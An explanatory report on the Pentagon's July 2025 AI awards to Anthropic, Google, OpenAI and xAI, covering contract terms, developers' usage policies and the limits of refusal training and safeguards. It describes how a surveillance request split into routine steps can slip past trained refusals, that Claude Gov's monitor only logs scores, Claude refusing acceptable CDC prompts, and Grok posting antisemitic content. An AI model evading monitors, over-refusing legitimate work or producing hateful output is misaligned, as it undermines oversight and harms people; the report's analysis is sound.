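# The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

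## What the Pentagon buys from AI developers, and how a developer can refuse a use

On 14 July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced awards worth up to $200 million each to four American developers of general-purpose AI models: Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and xAI (Grok). The Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, wanted the models and the companies' engineers for work ranging from office administration to combat. Within months it was in dispute with Anthropic over whether a developer that sells a model to the military may still forbid particular uses of it.

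The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. In announcing them, it described its mission as speeding up the military's adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield" (CDAO, 2025). It answers to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and can sign its own contracts. It also provides tools for the whole department, including GenAI.mil, a website where soldiers, civilian staff and contract employees can use generative AI on sensitive but unclassified information. CDAO says the site had one million users in 2026, who had entered nearly 40 million prompts.

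A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and then produce text, computer code or commands in response to a written request, called a prompt. The same model can summarise a procurement regulation or sort intelligence reports, so the purchase alone does not show how the Pentagon will use it.

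The awards were for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses tools and takes several steps by itself instead of only answering a question. A model could do some routine staff work this way. When the president orders the military to send Ukraine equipment from its own stocks, someone in the Army has to turn the text of the order into entries in the system that tracks which items go. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army had used generative AI for this. With a chatbot, a staff officer pastes in the order, reads the answer and types up the entries. An agentic model would open the order, look up which depots hold the items, write the entries and tell the officer which items it could not match. This would save the officer an afternoon, but the officer would no longer see every step.

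### The money and the agreement

Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, the most that the government may spend under the agreement. The amount it has legally committed, called the obligation, can be much lower. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* put the initial obligation under OpenAI's agreement at $1.9 million, about one per cent of the ceiling. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists the same agreement at $1,999,999, after an amendment that added a year to its term and one dollar to its value. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but that total is a poor guide to what the companies have earned.

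The legal instrument was an other transaction agreement, which is a binding contract despite its name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, the word "agreement" only distinguishes it from contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rules for buying things. Outside those rules, the two sides start with a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. These agreements are meant to attract companies that do not usually sell to the military and dislike its rules on accounting and intellectual property. The Pentagon can use one to build a prototype, which can be a new application of commercial technology. If the prototype succeeds and the company won the work in competition,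 the Pentagon can then give it a production deal without another competition. In fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon obligated more than $18 billion through prototype and production agreements of this kind.

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, negotiations start from the vendor's standard terms, including any list of forbidden uses. An other transaction agreement has no standard terms to start from. A developer can write in restrictions and the Pentagon can insist on broad rights, so the outcome depends on which side needs the deal more.

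Outsiders seldom get to read that outcome. *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access* (Poulson, 2025) found that USAspending.gov, the government's public record of its spending, left out other transaction agreements altogether, and in 2026 GAO told a Senate committee that agencies still did not report them consistently. Even a complete spending record would show only sums and dates, so a member of the public who wants the terms has to file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The original statute for these agreements, which Congress wrote for research projects, appears in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It shields a company's proposals from such requests for five years, along with business plans and technical information submitted in confidence. That protection does not extend to the signed agreement, but the Pentagon redacts agreements too, citing military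 secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The texts of the July 2025 awards came out only after a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Much of the remaining public knowledge comes from company announcements and court filings, written by parties with an interest in how the terms look.

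### Four points of refusal

A developer that objects to some use of its model can decline to sell the model, train it to refuse, run safeguards, or forbid the use by contract. Safeguards are systems around the model that detect, record or block certain requests while it is in use. The contract forbids the use through a usage policy, which lists what a customer agrees not to do with the model.

Suppose an analyst in a military agency has location records from several hundred thousand phones in the United States, which the agency bought from a data broker. The records contain no names. The analyst asks a model to work out where each phone spends the night, match those places to property records, and list the people who attended a series of protests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that current law would not prevent this. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on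 our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble such scattered data into a picture of any person's life, automatically and at massive scale. Amodei represents one side of the dispute, but if he is right about the law, a developer that wants to prevent this use has to do so itself.

**Declining to sell** is the simplest way. The developer makes the decision alone and has no breach to watch for, because the agency has no model. Anthropic has done this to other customers. By Amodei's account, it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. But declining to sell blocks every use, so the officer with the equipment order loses the model along with the analyst. Models also reach the military inside other companies' products.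 Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the integrator, the firm that assembles the system, may then govern how the military uses the model. A developer would therefore have to refuse its resellers too, or restrict them by contract. And the government may not accept the refusal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the company in February 2026 that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry to meet defence needs, to compel it to supply its models without its restrictions.

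A developer can **train the model to refuse** certain requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), published by The Intercept, recounts that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise drone strikes. Our analyst would see a refusal at once, and nobody at the developer would need to know about it. This works even on a classified network that the developer cannot reach, but the developer also cannot see when the model complies. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot view the Pentagon's prompts to Claude and cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, so to make it refuse more or less, Anthropic has to train a new model and the Pentagon has to install it.

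Trained refusal is also imprecise, because the model can judge a request only from the text it is given. If an analyst leaves out the protests and asks only for help joining two tables by night-time location, the request looks like ordinary data work. An agentic workflow may break the whole job into steps of that kind. Models also refuse acceptable requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement.

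The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so they can measure how it responds to the work they have in mind and bargain for a more compliant one. A contract document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft from the Pentagon, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation within hours. The signed text is still not public, so it remains unclear whether the phrase is in it, but by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon proposed a low refusal rate as a contract term.

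**Safeguards** sit outside the model. Typically a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of a forbidden use, reads the prompt or the answer, and the system then logs the exchange, alerts someone or cuts it off. A safeguard can in principle catch what a trained refusal misses, because it can compare many requests from one user and detect that routine steps add up to a list of protesters. Who can see and stop a breach depends on where the scores go and whether the system can block anything. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, a monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot read the scores and that the monitor cannot intervene.

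OpenAI describes a stronger position. It says it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, and can verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits. If so, OpenAI could block the analyst's use as it happens. Tillipman considers this perhaps the most meaningful protection available, but she notes that the contract allows the Pentagon all lawful uses, and the published parts do not specify what happens when a safeguard blocks one.

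**Forbidding the use by contract** allows the most exact wording. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* rules out deliberate tracking of US persons, including through commercially acquired personal data. Both seem to cover the analyst's request, though a determined lawyer would find grounds to dispute either. A list of forty protesters might not count as "mass" surveillance, and the tracking might not count as "deliberate" if the agency was looking for a foreign agent and found the Americans' names incidentally. Tillipman raises the second problem about a neighbouring OpenAI clause, which bars only "intentional" domestic surveillance.

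The larger weakness is that the customer, not the developer, sees a breach. The district court described Anthropic's policy as a purely contractual limit that the company cannot technically enforce or directly monitor. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know. The developer also depends on the customer to stop a breach, at least while it is happening. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects must usually keep working and claim money later. Under an other transaction agreement, it has whatever dispute procedure it negotiated. It may have a right to terminate, but termination withdraws the whole model and comes after the customer already has the output.

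A contractual ban still has some force. OpenAI could not normally sue over the protesters' constitutional rights, as Tillipman observes in Washington Technology, but it could sue over a breach of its own agreement. A written ban also gives agency officials a reason to refuse a request before anyone gives it to the model.

The Pentagon objects to developers setting any limits on lawful use. In its view, elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the military operates within the law, and a supplier that can rule out a lawful use takes part in that decision though no one voted for it. Some critics of military AI share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that private corporations are making determinations in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". Anthropic replies that it leaves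 military decisions to the military, but that a few uses are either beyond what its models can do reliably or incompatible with democratic values, whether or not the law yet prohibits them. How much a developer can in fact refuse once the military has its model depends on which of the four points remained after the awards of July 2025 and the agreements and lawsuits that followed.

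## How the four developers came to accept military work, 2018 to spring 2025

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published limits on military uses of their AI before the July 2025 awards. They wrote these limits without negotiating with the Pentagon and could change them the same way, and all three loosened theirs between January 2024 and February 2025. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, does not appear to have published any limit on military work as such before the awards.

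### Google: Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Google's limits grew out of a staff revolt. Under a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, the company was building software to identify cars, buildings and people in drone footage. Such software can help operators find and verify targets for drone strikes, as Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal study of how the Pentagon buys AI. In April 2018 employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter with more than 3,000 signatures, asking Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Dozens of workers resigned in protest the next month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

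Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already told staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it for such tasks. They also argued that Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to third parties, and that the project would damage the company's brand and its ability to hire.

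Management refused to cancel the contract, and Trope doubts that it had the right to. The contract is not public, but if it followed the ordinary federal rules, Google had to keep working during any dispute. Stopping would also have gone into the performance record that agencies check before awarding new work. Google could still decline to renew the contract, and it did. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, the company confirmed that decision days before it published a set of AI principles on 7 June 2018.

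In those principles Google listed four kinds of "AI applications we will not pursue":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though where there was a material risk of harm Google would still proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
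- surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies meant for ends that conflict with international law or human rights.

The pledge fell well short of what the staff had demanded. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the pledge would have excluded Project Maven. The principal purpose of Maven's software was to label objects in drone footage, and whether it "directly" facilitated injury depended on what the operator did with the labels. In the three years after Maven, Google took on work detecting corrosion on Navy vessels and supporting aircraft maintenance for the Air Force. It also won part of a large cloud contract with the CIA.

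At a forum in December 2019, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that recruits technology companies, said Google's withdrawal was regrettable but not typical, because 60 companies had applied for the unit's latest AI project. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the military software company Palantir, said at the same forum that AI was a military technology, or at least one with both military and civilian uses. He argued that in a choice between the United States and China, working with the US government was always the ethical decision. Thiel had a commercial interest in that view, but Google and OpenAI later used a milder version of it to justify their own policy changes.

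On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list. Love, Solon and Alba confirmed the deletion in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025) by comparing the page with earlier screenshots. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

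Google gave its reasons in a post on responsible AI, without mentioning that it had dropped anything. It said AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for using it safely. It also said that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

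Google dropped the specific bans on weapons and surveillance but kept parts of the old list as general commitments. It still undertook to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. An employee who learned of a weapons contract could have pointed to the sentence it broke in the 2018 text, but after February 2025 would have to argue that Google had weighed the benefits wrongly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new language was vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but Google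 had already been selling to the military for years.

### OpenAI: the end of the ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI began with the clearest ban of the four. Until 10 January 2024 its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy dropped the words "military and warfare" and prohibited customers from using the service to "harm yourself or others", for instance to "develop or use weapons". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) first reported the change, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reproduced screenshots of both versions. The change log at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirms the date but describes the revision only as making the policy clearer and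 more specific to each service.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix explained the new policy to The Intercept by saying that a principle such as "Don't harm others" is easy to remember and applies in many settings. Felix would not say whether that principle ruled out all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new policy made such discussions possible.

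The second explanation accounts for the deletion better than the first, since "military and warfare" was already easy to read. OpenAI told Engadget, for *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, that it was already working with DARPA and that its policy still barred communications surveillance. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording* repeats the point about surveillance.

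Outside experts considered OpenAI's new rule weaker. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, said that the new text shifted the priority from safety to compliance with the law. That matters for a military customer because much of what armies do with weapons is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought that the narrower word "weapons" let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop a weapon in the strict sense.

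The old ban may not have restrained much in practice. The Intercept reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and a review of custom chatbots on OpenAI's site suggested that military personnel were already using them for paperwork. At the Pentagon, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in November 2023 that most AI on offer was not yet technically mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

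OpenAI's models entered classified networks through Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its cloud for Top Secret government work in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft agreed with Palantir in August to offer the models alongside Palantir's targeting and data-analysis tools, for uses such as logistics, contracting and planning actions. No agency had yet bought the combination.

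On 24 October 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) set out its own approach to the subject. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that AI could help them protect people and deter adversaries. Its policies still prohibited anyone from using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons", and two internal teams would review each proposed national-security use. It gave logistics, translation, and the study of how to reduce civilian harm as examples of acceptable work.

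Six weeks later, on 4 December 2024, OpenAI went further than those examples by announcing a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, to improve American defences against drones. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with defense contractor Anduril for drone defense systems* describes this as OpenAI's first partnership in the defence sector. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats so that the combined system could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, 2024).

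OpenAI employees objected on internal forums the same day, though there was no petition. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which summarises messages seen by The Washington Post, they asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the system against aircraft with people in them. One employee thought the company was playing down the significance of working with a weapons manufacturer, while others supported the deal. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive and that elected governments needed the best technology because authoritarian states would build military AI in any case. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

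The executives' answer does not resolve an apparent conflict with OpenAI's own rules. The October statement prohibited destroying property, and an enemy drone is property. Read literally, the ban would cover helping to shoot one down, so the partnership depended on how OpenAI interpreted its policy. Suchman had expected something similar in January.

### Anthropic: exceptions for selected agencies

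Anthropic never banned military customers themselves, but its early rules would have excluded most of the uses they wanted. The company's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, made no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies, though it allowed American law enforcement some uses, such as office work and searching for missing persons. It prohibited customers from using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", and it barred businesses from covertly tracking or targeting people, including through "battlefield management applications".

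Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June 2024. It kept the ban on battlefield management and most of the ban on weapons. A new clause allowed Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailored the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers, provided that Anthropic judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

Anthropic also removed the verb "utilize" from its ban on weapons, which now covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them. This looks like an opening for armed forces, which mostly use weapons rather than make them. But *Expanding access to Claude for government*, which explained Anthropic's new exceptions that same month, said the ban remained in force and described it as covering "the design or use of weapons".

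The exceptions let carefully selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert campaigns of influence or sabotage, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's own scale of how dangerous a model could be, so a more capable model would need a new decision. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because AI, used responsibly, could help elected governments serve their citizens and promote peace and security.

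On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies would get Claude inside Palantir's AI platform, running on Amazon Web Services. The announcement covers the Claude 3 and 3.5 models (Business Wire, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*). The companies described the work as processing large amounts of complex data and finding patterns in it (Axios, *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, 2024). The system could hold information classified up to secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*.

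Palantir now acted as an intermediary between Anthropic and the soldiers and analysts who used its models. Anthropic's restrictions applied to the Pentagon through the usage policy that platform partners such as Palantir agreed to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the Pentagon version of that policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From March 2025, the same partners supplied Claude Gov.

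Meanwhile, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a firm to support classified projects. The court did not date the clearance, but found that the agency had granted it while Anthropic's restrictions were in place. Although a facility clearance concerns the company rather than the behaviour of its models, the Pentagon had not treated those restrictions as a reason to deny Anthropic access to classified information.

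### What each company still forbade in spring 2025

| Developer | Weapons and force | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No specific ban; a general commitment to international law | No specific ban; a general commitment to human rights |
| OpenAI | Harming people, destroying property, developing weapons | Communications surveillance |
| Anthropic | Designing or using weapons; lethal autonomous warfare | Tracking people without their consent; mass surveillance of Americans |
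| xAI | No limit on military use known | No limit on military use known |

Anthropic's list of restrictions was the longest and included more than the two that were later disputed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), government customers were still using Claude only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats in October 2025, and Anthropic was still planning to let the Pentagon use it for cyber operations under human supervision.

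The differences would have mattered to an analyst who wanted to turn purchased phone records into a list of protesters. Anthropic's rules covered the request as tracking people without their consent and, if the list was long enough, also as mass surveillance. OpenAI's ban on communications surveillance did not clearly cover it, because the records show where phones were, not what anyone said on them. Before February 2025, an objector at Google could have asked whether the work violated "internationally accepted norms" of surveillance, a vague standard but one specific to surveillance. By spring, the objector could appeal only to human rights in general and to Google's own weighing of benefits and risks.

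## The awards of July 2025: what was bought and on what terms

By the summer of 2025 the four developers' rules on military work ranged from Anthropic's long list of forbidden uses to no known rule at xAI. CDAO made awards to all four within a month, on almost identical published terms. OpenAI received the first on 16 June. The next day a CDAO official told Breaking Defense that partnerships with other frontier AI companies would follow "in the coming weeks" (*'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). On 14 July CDAO added Anthropic, Google and xAI and presented the four awards as a single effort.

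### What CDAO announced

In its announcement, CDAO said it wanted the companies' "technology and talent" to develop agentic AI workflows "across a variety of mission areas". Doug Matty, who headed the office, listed warfighting, intelligence, business and "enterprise information systems", the computer systems that serve the whole department. These areas cover both the officer who turns an equipment order into database entries and the analyst who sorts phone records. Matty also wanted AI to support "Joint mission essential tasks", the things a command made up of several services must be able to do to carry out its mission. CDAO did not name any specific task that an agent would perform.

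CDAO called its approach "commercial-first". The Pentagon would adapt models that companies already sold, with the companies' help, instead of commissioning its own. This gets soldiers a current model sooner. The Pentagon also starts from a product whose maker has already decided which requests it should refuse, which is rarely true of equipment built to a military specification.

The four awards paid for development, with the companies' own people working on the Pentagon's problems. Everyday access to chatbots was to come mainly through other routes, which CDAO listed. Combatant commands and senior staff could use various models through an Army workspace powered by Ask Sage, a company that resells AI to government. Other users would find models inside the Pentagon's data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the project Google had left. CDAO was also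 working with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, to get better prices on models and computing power.

CDAO added that it had signed the agreements under its own "organic acquisition authority", and that this proved the Pentagon could buy at the speed of new technology. Public records support the claim about authority, since they list CDAO as the awarding office for all four agreements. The claim about speed is harder to judge. Only four weeks separated OpenAI's award from the others, but a former Pentagon contracting official later said that some of the companies had been under consideration for months. CDAO also had reasons to advertise its usefulness. Breaking Defense reported in June that key posts there had been vacant since the change of administration and that there were rumours of a merger or closure.

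### Two million dollars each

The Pentagon publishes a short notice of each large contract on the day of the award. Its notice for OpenAI, in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), describes a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" valued at $200 million. "Fixed amount" means the two sides settle the price in advance, instead of the government repaying the company's costs. OpenAI was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national-security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Most of the work would be done in and around Washington and end in July 2026. At signing, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 from its research budget.

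The notices for the other three, in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), repeat this text almost word for word and list the same sum to the dollar. They name Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. xAI must have signed through AIQ Phase, because CDAO announced three new recipients that day and the other two were Anthropic and Google. The notices do not mention xAI or Elon Musk, so a search for either name would not have found the award.

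The four companies had different products, but each got the same price for the same job, described in one sentence. This suggests that CDAO set up the agreements first and meant to settle the tasks later.

| Company | Notice published | Committed at signing | End date in the notice | End date in the contract record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 2026 | 15 June 2027, extended from 15 June 2026 |
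| Anthropic | 14 July 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 2026 | 14 July 2027 |
| Google | 14 July 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 2026 | 14 July 2027 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | 14 July 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 2026 | 14 July 2027 |

The end dates in the last column come from HigherGov, which files each agreement under its number. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* (Anthropic), *HQ08832590013* (Google) and *HQ08832590015* (AIQ Phase) each list a two-year term. Anthropic also described its agreement as lasting two years. The July 2026 date in the notices may refer only to the first batch of work, with a second year available for more.

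HigherGov lists each agreement as worth up to about $2 million, rather than $200 million, and already "100% funded". If that reflects the contracts, the Pentagon could spend up to about $198 million more under each on later orders but did not have to place any.

The total commitment to OpenAI was still about $2 million at the time of the one-dollar amendment, nine months into the original twelve, in a record that HigherGov dates to 31 March 2026. Breaking Defense had expected OpenAI to fare better. It called the award a "stark contrast" to the many large Pentagon technology contracts that have huge advertised totals, run for as much as a decade and guarantee only a small part of the money, because OpenAI's notice gave an end date only about a year away.

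For the other three, the available records date from August 2025, and no later figure appears to be public. Google or xAI may have received more since then. Anthropic probably did not receive much more, given the government's break with it in February 2026. Even for OpenAI, the record shows only what the Pentagon committed, not what it has paid or what it got in return. The notices and the database also omit the tasks, the milestones and any test results. The four agreements do not cover all of the Pentagon's spending on the companies' models, because purchases through resellers such as Palantir fall under other contracts.

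HigherGov lists all four agreements as competed but doesn't give the number of bidders. A competed agreement can be followed by a production deal without another competition, so a $2 million agreement could lead to a much larger one.

### Four descriptions of the work

The Pentagon described four identical jobs, but the companies described rather different ones.

OpenAI (2025) wrote that it would help the Pentagon find out how frontier AI could transform "its administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, analysis of programme and purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". OpenAI's post did not mention warfighting, which came first in the Pentagon's notice for the same agreement, so it gave readers a much narrower idea of the deal. Both descriptions can be accurate if the agreement allowed combat work and the first projects were administrative.

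OpenAI also said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies, and one of its officials told Breaking Defense that the policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. But a lot of military work is neither health care nor weapons use, such as planning a supply route for an artillery unit or summarising intelligence that an officer then uses to pick a target. A model could do both, and whether the policies allowed these uses depended on how OpenAI interpreted them, as with the Anduril partnership in December 2024.

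Anthropic described its plans in more detail. Its staff would work with the Pentagon to find where AI could help most, then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning that the models would be trained further on the military's own data to improve their performance on military tasks. Anthropic would also work with defence experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and would exchange performance data and feedback from operations with the Pentagon.

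Anthropic advertised its "strict usage policies" as one of the things that made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national-security work. Its policy for Pentagon work already contained the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, but their legal status under the new agreement is unclear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as one that platform partners had accepted, and neither the Pentagon's notice nor Anthropic's statement shows whether the direct agreement with CDAO repeated it.

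Google offered the most hardware. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Jim Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector subsidiary, listed what the Pentagon might use: Google's Tensor Processing Units (chips designed for AI), its Agentspace product for running AI agents across an organisation, and its data centres throughout the contiguous United States. Google had also obtained approval to run its cloud for secret and top secret data on machines with no connection to the internet. Anthropic depended on Amazon for infrastructure in its national-security work, whereas Google could supply its own model, chips and data centres. Kelly called Google's AI "responsible" but did not mention any forbidden use. Google had deleted its specific bans on weapons and surveillance five months earlier.

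xAI (2025) used the award to open a government business. It offered Grok 4, then its newest model, along with a research tool called Deep Search, custom models for national security, and engineers with security clearances. Models for classified networks would be available "soon". Federal agencies could also now buy its products through the GSA schedule, a catalogue of suppliers with terms agreed in advance. Like Google, xAI did not mention any limits on use. The company originally called the package "Grok for Government", as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* quoted it on the day, and has since retitled its own page "xAI for Government".

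### The dispute over xAI

On 4 July 2025, ten days before the award, Musk said that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Within days the chatbot was posting antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. It called itself "MechaHitler" and recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts, according to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. xAI apologised, and days later it began offering Grok to US government agencies, according to Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies*.

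A group of Jewish Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Grok's antisemitic posts, calling them "widespread, repeated, and shockingly detailed" (Jewish Insider, *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, 2025). The posts had begun right after Musk announced a change to the model, and the lawmakers were more worried about control of the model than about offensive language in the Pentagon. They asked whether Musk could directly influence what the government's version produced. An officer who relies on a model to summarize intelligence would want to know whether its owner can change its judgements from one week to the next. That depends partly on whether the Pentagon runs a fixed copy that the developer cannot alter. Anthropic later showed in court that the Pentagon ran such a copy of Claude, but no comparable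 evidence about Grok was public when the lawmakers wrote.

How xAI got the award was also in question. Until May 2025 Musk had worked for the Trump administration, leading its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The headline of Mathews (2025), *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, contrasted that work with the new contract. Senator Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, raised the matter in a letter to Hegseth on 10 September. She cited the former contracting official, who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. According to reports cited in the same letter, xAI had not been in the running before March 2025 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*). Musk was then still in government, with access to sensitive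 data on contracts, personnel and national security.

Warren gave the Pentagon until 24 September to answer these questions:

- Had officials discussed the contract with Musk while Musk worked for the government?
- Had the contract gone through a DOGE review?
- What was xAI's scope of work, and how did its contract differ from the other three?
- How did the Pentagon plan to use Grok?
- Who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure?

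Warren also saw no sign that the contract stopped Musk from collecting national-security data and using it elsewhere, including against competitors.

The evidence of favouritism is circumstantial, and it comes from a political opponent of the administration. Musk had fallen out with President Trump before the award. An AFP report carried by SpaceWar described heated public exchanges over the president's budget bill, after which Musk apologised for some messages. This makes it less likely that the award on 14 July was a reward for loyalty, though the decision to consider xAI may date from when the two were still close. The public terms do not favour xAI, which got the same sum and job description as Anthropic and Google. CDAO also had a plain reason to include xAI, which was one of the few American companies training frontier models.

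None of this shows whether CDAO tested Grok after the July posts, or considered them at all. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment on the day of the award, and in its announcement CDAO gave one general reason for choosing all four companies, that they were leading American companies. Warren noted that Musk had marketed Grok as "unfiltered". That might have appealed to a military customer tired of refusals, but no Pentagon official publicly gave it as a reason.

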